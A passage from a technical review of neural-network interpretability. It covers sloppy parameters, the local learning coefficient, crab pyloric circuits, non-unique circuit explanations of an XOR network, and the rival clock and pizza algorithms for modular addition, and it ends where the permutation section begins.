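They then looked for a low-dimensional map that would preserve these distances. The predictions could have spread over 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances and 50 captured 98%. For test pictures, which the networks had not trained on, three dimensions captured 63% and 50 captured 95%. In a smaller experiment with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the figures were 84% and 96%.

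Architecture affected the path most, then the training algorithm and batch size. A large residual network followed much the same path as a small one but moved along it faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path once they trained on correct labels.

These similarities are only in the networks' outputs. A fully connected network and a convolutional network have quite different parts, so they cannot literally share a circuit, yet their predictions on the training images followed similar paths. Their predictions on the test images differed more, and the median test error was 39.7% for the fully connected networks and 9.6% for the large residual networks.

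Mao and colleagues set out in 2025 to explain why the paths occupy so few dimensions. The PC12 model has a thin range of predictions because its equations cannot produce many different curves. That explanation fails for deep networks, which can fit even random labels. They argue that the cause is the task, and work this out for linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. If $r_t$ is the list of prediction errors after $t$ steps of gradient descent, then

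$$r_t = (I - \alpha K)^t\, r_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $K$ is the matrix of correlations between the training inputs. At every step, the part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha\lambda_i$.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the step size is 0.5. After ten steps, training has removed 99.9% of the first part of the error, 40% of the second, 5% of the third and 0.5% of the fourth. The predictions have therefore moved almost entirely in one or two directions.

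The number of dimensions depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the inputs decay, how long training lasts, and how large the true weights are compared with the initial ones. When the true weights were about nine times as large as the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions covered 95% of the variation over a wide range of training times and decay rates. Large initial weights raise the number because each run keeps more of its starting point. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which networks that started very far from the usual initial weights did not stay in a few dimensions. The formulas apply to linear models and some closely related models. The evidence that the explanation extends to deep networks is that linear models trained on the same pictures were observed to trace out a similar set of predictions.

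### When curvature is not enough

The Hessian and the Fisher matrix describe a valley of good settings by its curvature at one point. In networks, this curvature can be zero in directions that still affect the loss. Suppose the ReLU unit from earlier should output zero, so that its loss is proportional to $(wv)^2$. The loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. At the centre of the cross, the loss rises as soon as both weights move away from zero, but every second derivative is zero, which wrongly suggests that both weights are free.

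Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces curvature with volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt it to a single trained network. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

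sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is quadratic in all $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A lower value means that more settings do nearly as well. Where the valley has a simple shape, the coefficient equals half the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. In other cases the two differ:

| Loss near the minimum | Half the rank of the Hessian | Local learning coefficient |
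|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(w_1w_2 - 6)^2$, on the curve $w_1w_2 = 6$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$, at the centre of the cross | 0 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$, at the origin | 0 | 1/4 |

The second row is the ReLU unit with an output of $6x$. It has two weights and one rescaling symmetry, which leaves one effective parameter and a coefficient of one half. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves a similar rule for networks with polynomial units. At suitable points, the coefficient is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. Exact values are still rare, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only an upper bound for three-layer networks.

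For large networks researchers have to estimate the coefficient. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards $w^*$ to keep the walk local. With $n$ training examples, their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\right),$$

where the bar denotes an average over the walk. In deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, the estimates were accurate for models with up to 100 million weights. In ResNet18, an image classifier, stronger implicit regularisation (a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum) went with a lower coefficient and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true coefficient of ResNet18, so only comparisons between similar networks mean much.

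The coefficient also helps predict which of several equally good solutions a learner will find. In Bayesian learning with $n$ examples, the probability of the region around a minimum with loss $L$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. If two solutions have the same loss but their coefficients differ by one half, the more degenerate one is about 100 times as probable after 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. *Patterning* (2026) builds on this principle to influence which algorithm a network learns. However, ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling, so the formula is only a guide to its results.

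*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows the trade-off between fit and degeneracy in a small network that must compress six features into two dimensions. One solution represents five of the features, with a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7. Another represents all six and lowers the loss to 0.048, but it fixes two more weights and a bias, which raises the coefficient by 3/2 to 8.5.

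### Degeneracy as a guide to mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using degeneracy to find out how a network works. They argue that if many weights can change without affecting the computation, the weights obscure it, and a description that ignores such changes should be easier to interpret. They identify three sources of degeneracy inside a network: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer, and several ReLU units switching on for exactly the same inputs.

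Suppose two neurons always have the same activation $h$ on the training data, and a later unit adds them with weights of 1 and 1. Weights of 2 and 0 would give the same total, $2h$, so a network with those weights would behave identically on that data. But setting the second neuron to zero halves the total in the first network and changes nothing in the second, so an ablation test would give different circuits for the two networks.

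Bushnaq and colleagues count the weights that matter by changing the usual definition of the learning coefficient in two ways. They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference from the original network's outputs, because two different functions can have the same training loss. They also fix the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at a chosen value instead of letting it shrink to zero, because a trained network contains some noise that is not worth explaining. The network's effective parameter count is twice the resulting coefficient.

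The count depends on the tolerance. For a single weight with a loss of $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small, the coefficient is 1/4 at a coarse tolerance, where the quartic term dominates, and 1/2 at a fine tolerance, where the quadratic term dominates. The two terms are equal at $w = c$, so the change happens at a loss of around $c^4$, or 0.0001 if $c$ is 0.1. The paper puts it at $c^{1/4}$, which appears to be a slip. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest choosing it to suit the question, for instance by using the variation between training runs. A modeller who reduces a sloppy model must similarly choose when to stop.

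The learning coefficient averages over all the data, but a mechanism may be active on only some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for components of the weights that one can remove on particular inputs without affecting the output. A component that matters for French text but not for computer code, say, would be a free direction only on the code. The method finds such groups of inputs without researchers having to choose them in advance.

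### Rhythms in lobsters and crabs

In the PC12 model, the 704 parameter settings that fit the data reflected what the modellers did not know about one kind of cell. Different animals can also have different settings. The best-known example comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron in it fire repeatedly in a fixed order, producing the pyloric rhythm.

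Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to a strength that nearly fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. They then simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits. About 20% fired in the right order. As a stricter test, they compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the animals' range on all 15 features.

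The successful circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength included in the search. The seventh, from the neuron that fires second to the one that fires third, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. It is also weak in the animal. Even among circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on every feature, most synapses still varied over their whole range.

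A grid of separate values does not show whether the solutions are connected. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) let all 31 conductances of the model vary continuously and fitted them to a recording from a crab. They found a path between two very different settings along which the model kept reproducing the rhythm. Small steps off the path in the stiffest directions destroyed the rhythm. When they drew each conductance independently from its acceptable range, the circuit rarely worked. As in the PC12 model, a wide range for each parameter did not mean that the parameters could vary independently.

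None of this proves that real animals differ so much. *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. But *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* reports large differences in crabs. Levels of ion channel mRNA varied up to fivefold between neurons of the same type, and the levels of some pairs of transcripts rose and fell together.

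The most direct evidence complicates the idea that these differences compensate for each other. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022), Anwar, Martinez and colleagues recorded from 28 crab ganglia. The rhythm's period ranged from 0.4 to 2 seconds, but one neuron, LP, always started firing at about the same fraction of the cycle. Its synaptic currents and its own membrane currents both varied widely between animals, yet in 19 crabs no measure of one was linearly correlated with any measure of the other.

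Anwar and colleagues then cut LP off from its natural inputs and injected 80 artificial synaptic currents of different shapes. The features of the current that varied least between animals had the greatest effect on when LP fired. They concluded that crabs keep the timing similar by tightly controlling the features that determine it, while letting the others vary. In sloppy-model terms, the animals share the stiff combinations and differ in the sloppy ones. They could not exclude more complicated compensation, since they tested only pairwise linear correlations and measured only some of the membrane currents.

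### Unknown parameters and unknown descriptions

Two networks trained from different starting weights, like two crabs, each have their own actual parameter values, and neither set is an estimate of the other. A small eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix therefore means something different for a network than for the PC12 model. In the PC12 model, it means that the data barely constrain a combination of rates that nobody has measured. In a network, the weights are known, and a small eigenvalue means that the corresponding change to them would hardly affect the outputs.

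Interpretability researchers can also intervene in ways that biologists can't. They can set any activation in a network to any value, leave everything else as it was, and repeat the test on as many inputs as needed. Injecting an artificial current into a neuron is about as close as a physiologist gets to patching an activation, and Anwar and colleagues could do it only one cell at a time, after blocking the natural inputs with a drug.

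Modellers of the PC12 cell and the pyloric circuit assumed the wiring and had to infer the parameter values. Someone who studies GPT-2 instead has to infer a simpler description of the network: which parts to group together, which to leave out and what the remaining parts compute.

Loose weights do not by themselves make that inference uncertain. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its weights, but zeroing the unit still removes $6x$ from the output. Reordering the units changes only their labels. The circuit stays the same in both cases. Moving weight between the two neurons with equal activations, however, changes the result of ablation. This matters for a claim about all networks trained on a task, since training could have produced either version. For a claim about one particular network, the weights are fixed and the ablation has a definite result. The remaining uncertainty is about how to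 describe that network, since several explanations may fit the same weights.

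## A small network that computes XOR

In a large model, nobody can list every explanation that fits the weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list them all. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Tens of thousands of explanations of this network passed the tests that interpretability researchers normally use.

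### Where first or what first

Explaining a network means identifying where in it a computation happens and what algorithm the computation follows. Méloux and colleagues divide the field's methods by whether researchers look for the location or the algorithm first.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as they did for the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which identifies indirect objects. The circuit's error is the share of inputs $X$ on which its output differs from the full network's:

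$$\text{error}(C) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[f_C(x) \neq f(x)\right].$$

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit with zero error agrees with the network on all four. To interpret the circuit, researchers label each neuron's activations as 0 or 1 and assign the neuron a logic gate. This mapping is consistent if, for every input to the network, each gate takes the labels of its neuron's inputs and outputs the label of that neuron's activation.

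In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the activations. They test a proposed location with interchange interventions, which patch the activations that supposedly hold a variable $v$ from an input $x'$ into a run on another input $x$. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of $N$ such trials in which the outputs agree:

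$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{net}}(x;\, v \leftarrow x') = f_{\text{alg}}(x;\, v \leftarrow x')\right].$$

Both strategies gave many answers for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations for each, or about 45,500 explanations. They tried only two candidate algorithms for the other strategy, and found 159 perfect minimal mappings from the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100%, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons. At least one of the two algorithms therefore had 80 or more of these mappings.

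### Two readings of three neurons

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about these results, builds a smaller XOR network by hand. It has three hidden neurons, and every neuron outputs approximately 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not:

$$h_1 = [x_1 > \tfrac12], \quad h_2 = [x_2 > \tfrac12], \quad h_3 = [x_1 + x_2 > \tfrac32], \quad y = [h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 > \tfrac12].$$

Two imaginary students then try to explain the network. One calculates $a_1 = h_1 - h_3$, which means "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", and $a_2 = h_2 - h_3$, which means "$x_2$ but not $x_1$". On this reading, the output neuron is an OR gate. The other calculates $b_1 = 1 - h_3$, or "not both", and $b_2 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, or "at least one", and concludes that the output neuron is an AND gate.

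| $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $a_1, a_2$ | $a_1$ OR $a_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ | $b_1$ AND $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both students are right in every row, because the output neuron responds only to the total $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$, which equals both $a_1 + a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2 - 1$. For the same reason, interchange interventions on these signals can't distinguish the students' algorithms. The network does exactly what an OR gate would do if we replace $a_1$ with its value from another input and hold $a_2$ fixed, and what an AND gate would do if we replace $b_1$ and hold $b_2$ fixed, so both algorithms have an IIA of 100%.

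*Paper Spotlight* calls the two readings inconsistent and treats the choice between them as subjective. Patching single neurons shows that each reading is also incomplete. If we switch $h_3$ on for the input (1, 0), the output drops to 0, as the AND reading predicts, because $b_1$ and $b_2$ are now both 0. But $a_2$ is now −1, which is not a valid input to an OR gate. If we switch $h_3$ off for the input (1, 1), the output rises to 1, as the OR reading predicts, but $b_2$ is now 2, which is not a valid Boolean value. The original formula for $y$ handles both cases, and the students' gates are partial summaries of it.

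### Renamings, idle parts and real rivals

In the same network, one circuit can have more than a hundred interpretations. If we interpret each neuron separately, we can call a hidden neuron's high activation either 1 or 0, which gives $2^3 = 8$ ways to label the three hidden neurons. The output neuron receives only four of the eight possible patterns of hidden activity, so its gate can output either 0 or 1 for each of the other four, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. The circuit therefore has $8 \times 16 = 128$ consistent mappings.

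The eight labellings are different names for the same thing. The 16 gates conflict because each implies a different set of outputs for the missing patterns, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$ on with $h_3$ off. Patching can produce all four missing patterns, and the results rule out all but one gate. The 535.8 interpretations per circuit probably include both kinds of variation, and such a test might rule out many of those that conflict.

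Idle parts can inflate the number of circuits in a similar way. The hand-built network has seven connections with non-zero weights, and all of them are necessary to compute XOR. Two other possible connections, from $x_2$ to $h_1$ and from $x_1$ to $h_2$, have a weight of zero. If we count circuits with and without each of these, we get four zero-error circuits but still only one mechanism. A fourth hidden neuron with no effect on the output would add three more idle connections and raise the count to 32.

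The count also depends on how sparse a circuit has to be. Méloux and colleagues counted only sufficiently sparse circuits, which excludes many of the padded ones. In the hand-built network, a limit of eight connections would leave three of the four circuits, seven would leave one, and six would leave none, even though the network computes XOR perfectly. The figure of 85 therefore doesn't count distinct mechanisms, and a different limit could have made it larger or smaller. Idle neurons cannot explain the 159 mappings, because a minimal mapping has none.

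Testing each circuit under the conditions that produced the others can help show whether they are competing explanations or variants of the same one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with language models and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also used six small transformers that had each learned two rules and relied on different components for each rule. Those circuits differed in both structure and function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines when two interpretations are equivalent and proves that one can assess this from the similarity of the networks' internal representations.

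### Choosing the smallest circuit

A natural response to so many circuits is to keep only the smallest. This removes idle parts, but it can pick out a minor contributor. Suppose we add two hidden neurons to the hand-built network, one computing "at least one" ($o$) and the other "not both" ($n$), and change the output to

$$y = [\,10h_1 + 10h_2 - 20h_3 + o + n > \tfrac32\,].$$

This network still computes XOR. Either the three original neurons, with seven connections, or the two new ones, with six, can do so alone. The rule selects the two new neurons. But when the answer changes from 0 to 1, the total rises by 11, and the original neurons supply 10 of that. The smallest circuit is enough to compute XOR, but it is a poor account of what drives the output in this network because it leaves out the neurons that contribute most.

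A network can also have more than one smallest circuit. If it contains two identical copies of $h_3$ and works with either one alone, there are two smallest circuits, and the most accurate explanation mentions both copies. Even a unique smallest circuit can have several interpretations, as the two students' readings show.

### Wider networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations when they widened the hidden layers, and fewer when they trained the network on more logic gates at once, up to four. Both results make sense if spare capacity is part of the cause. A wider network has more neurons that can duplicate a computation or add steps that don't change its result, while computing more gates uses some of those neurons.

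They also looked at a network that classifies handwritten digits. Searching the whole network was impractical, so they searched only its last layers and found 3,209 circuits that passed. Non-uniqueness is therefore not limited to a task with four inputs. But the last layers work with features that earlier layers have extracted, so this test covers only a simple final step of the classification. The counts of 3,209 and 85 are also a poor guide to which network is more ambiguous, since both depend on how many connections the search could include or omit.

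*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) trained small networks on Boolean tasks to find out when equivalent circuits appear. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a stronger predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. A researcher who finds hundreds of circuits for an easy task may therefore have found only one mechanism.

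### When any algorithm fits any network

The students' signals were simple sums and differences of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens if researchers can extract variables with much more complicated functions. They use an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates. An interchange intervention then replaces some of the new coordinates with their values from another input and converts the result back:

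$$h(x) \;\xrightarrow{\;\varphi\;}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{swap}\;}\; z' \;\xrightarrow{\;\varphi^{-1}\;}\; h'.$$

The network continues from $h'$, and its output counts as correct if it matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

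This result is possible because the activations contain the whole input. The map can in effect compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, then produce activations that make the network give the same output. The computation that researchers attribute to the network may therefore take place in the map.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by training them on two tasks. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of items and must distinguish cases where both pairs match or both differ from cases where only one pair matches. A network with three layers of 16 neurons solved this with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA of two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that their variables were no longer easy to find there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect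 in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached an IIA of more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

In the other task, models from Pythia, a family of open language models, had to name the person who receives something in a short story. The non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but its IIA under the most complex map was close to perfect from the start. With a linear map, the IIA followed the model's ability much more closely.

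A third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item and leaves all the comparisons for later, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for it. More importantly, when they tested the language-model alignment on stories with names that were not in the map's training data, the IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. Testing an alignment on unfamiliar inputs can expose a map that has only memorised the training set.

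Restricting the maps to linear functions blocks the theorem, and most work on language models already does this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They show the danger of a permissive class with a circuit that computes its final answer in one step and copies it to the output, while another variable is unused. A change of variables makes this circuit count as implementing a two-step algorithm, but intervening on one of those steps requires replacing a rule in the circuit as well as a value.

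They knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable, though other researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Assuming linearity therefore seems reasonable for many language-model features, but it does not guarantee a unique explanation, because the two students' signals are both linear.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter if the purpose is to predict and control a network. Someone who only needs to know how the network will respond to an input or a planned change can use any of several explanations. *Paper Spotlight* adds that even a non-unique explanation can show that a network has learned the wrong thing from its training data.

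This works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions for the intended use. The two students agree on all four inputs, so either account can predict XOR. The choice matters for a plan to edit $h_3$, because each account misses some of the possible results. A researcher can often settle the matter by checking whether the surviving explanations predict the same outcome for that edit, without deciding which is true.

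For people who want to understand the network itself, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests, including some based on causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions even when this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction must assign each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

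This requirement distinguishes between the students. In the AND reading, $h_3$ alone can represent "not both", and $h_1$ and $h_2$ can represent "at least one", which counts as on when either unit is on. The AND gate then gives the right output for all eight patterns of hidden activity. The OR reading fails because both of its signals need $h_3$.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier search of a network trained on hierarchical equality, which could not find separate groups of neurons for the algorithm's variables. The variables could be found only after rotating the layer's coordinates. But if we allow any linear change of coordinates in the XOR network, $a_1$ and $a_2$ can each have their own coordinate, and the OR reading meets the criterion again. A criterion strict enough to leave only one reading of a toy network may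 therefore rule out every reading of a trained one.

A third reply is that several explanations may be legitimate at once, which philosophers of science call explanatory pluralism. This fits the two cell-cycle models well, since each explains something the other does not. The students' readings are also compatible if we take them as summaries of the same arithmetic. Pluralism helps less with the 16 possible gates for the output neuron, because they imply different results for the same experiment and at most one can be right.

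Accuracy alone may not identify the best explanation either. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that nearly always compares items correctly but mistakes one pair for a match. An algorithm that includes this mistake would fit the network perfectly. The plain equality algorithm fits slightly less well, but it is simpler, and it lets us say that the network has made an error. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such explanations by how well they predict and generalise. That standard would rule out the alignment maps that failed on new names, but it could not separate the two readings of the XOR network by their outputs, because every input has already been tried.

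## Rival accounts of networks trained on modular addition and permutations

The XOR network was small enough for a computer to list its explanations. Networks that add numbers modulo 59 or combine permutations of five items are too large for that, but they are simple enough that several groups have tried to work out the whole algorithm. The groups published different algorithms for networks of similar or identical design, and later work has resolved part of the disagreement.

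### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training data. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later began to add the others correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking.

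In their account, the network treats numbers as angles. Let $p$ be the modulus and let $\omega = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The embedding of a number $a$ contains $\cos \omega a$ and $\sin \omega a$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers combine two such points using the identity

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

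and the matching identity for the sine. The final weights then give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

A single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

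Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and described a rival. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. The clock has to multiply features of $a$ by features of $b$. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on another. With constant weights, attention can only add the two embeddings.

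Adding them turns out to be enough. The midpoint between two points on the circle is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Its direction depends on the sum $a+b$, except that a negative factor in front flips it to the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. The MLP can ignore the flip by taking absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, since $|x| = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. It can then double the angle with the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The two algorithms give answer $c$ the scores

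$$\text{clock: } \cos(\omega(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

When $p=12$, $k=1$, $a=3$ and $b=9$, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is at the centre. The pizza factor is $|\cos(-90°)| = 0$, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero. The clock algorithm still gives the right answer, 0, a score of 1 and gives every other answer a lower score. For 5 and 7, which have the same sum, the pizza factor is 0.87 and both algorithms choose correctly. One can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on $a-b$.

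When the modulus is odd, such as 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on the circle, but some pairs come close, and extra circles help with those pairs. For numbers 29 apart, the pizza factor is only 0.027 at $k=1$ but 0.999 at $k=2$.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to changes in the two embeddings. The responses should be the same if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, and usually different if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the average spread in the right answer's score among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on $a-b$.

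| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When each network's embedding was reduced to a single circle, the constant-attention network failed completely at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the reduced constant-attention network's scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit would not have been enough to identify the algorithm.

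Zhong and colleagues tested how architecture affects the choice between the clock and pizza algorithms by training networks whose attention mixed constant and ordinary weights. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to the clock. Their explanation is that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms. Many others used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in circles.

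### The same disc in both networks

The two networks look much more alike on the inside. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the hidden neurons, before the ReLU. In earlier experiments, these inputs nearly always had the form

$$\cos(\omega a + \phi_L) + \cos(\omega b + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed angles for each neuron. If the two angles are always equal, the inputs to all the neurons with one frequency together form the pizza's disc. If the angles vary independently, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records $a$ and $b$ separately. Neither case gives the clock's circle, because that would require a product of the two inputs at this stage.

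Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the original clock and pizza networks. In both, a flat disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the neurons were most active when $a$ was close to $b$. They concluded that the two architectures use the same algorithm and that the pure clock does not arise naturally.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the two networks' outputs differ. The clock network's distance irrelevance of 0.85 implies that $a-b$ accounts for at most 28% of the variance in the right answer's score, compared with as much as 97% in the pizza network. Both networks pass through a disc, but the rest of the clock network removes much of the dependence on $a-b$. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on whether the description stops at the disc or continues to the scores. The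 output tests ruled out the clock for the constant-attention network, but they were weaker evidence that the other network was a clock, because a different computation could also produce scores that depend little on $a-b$.

### A common template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description of both algorithms based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about one large modulus into problems about smaller ones. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number the cosets have in common.

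A neuron can detect a coset if its frequency shares a suitable factor with the modulus. Modulo 12, a cosine of frequency 4 that peaks at 0 is positive only at 0, 3, 6 and 9, which form a coset. A cosine of frequency 5 with the same peak is positive only at 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10. These five numbers are not a true coset, but McCracken and colleagues call them an approximate coset because they are neighbours when one counts in steps of five. Approximate cosets also exist when the modulus is prime and so has no suitable factor.

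The theory of McCracken and colleagues predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, for modulus 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score, and seven are enough for modulus 1,000. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly logarithmically. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that detect exact cosets.

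The template reconciles the rival accounts by leaving out how a network computes each score, so it gives no prediction for pairs like 3 and 9. Finding out which inputs are hard for a network still requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

A better choice of coordinates can also remove an apparent difference between algorithms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the networks with frequencies suited to addition. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3, so multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the network's embedding used only a few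 frequencies, and its algorithm turned out to be addition on a circle.

### Matrices or cosets

The dispute about permutations concerned networks with the same architecture and training. Each network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. It receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five items and has to output the result of applying one after the other, which depends on which rearrangement comes first.

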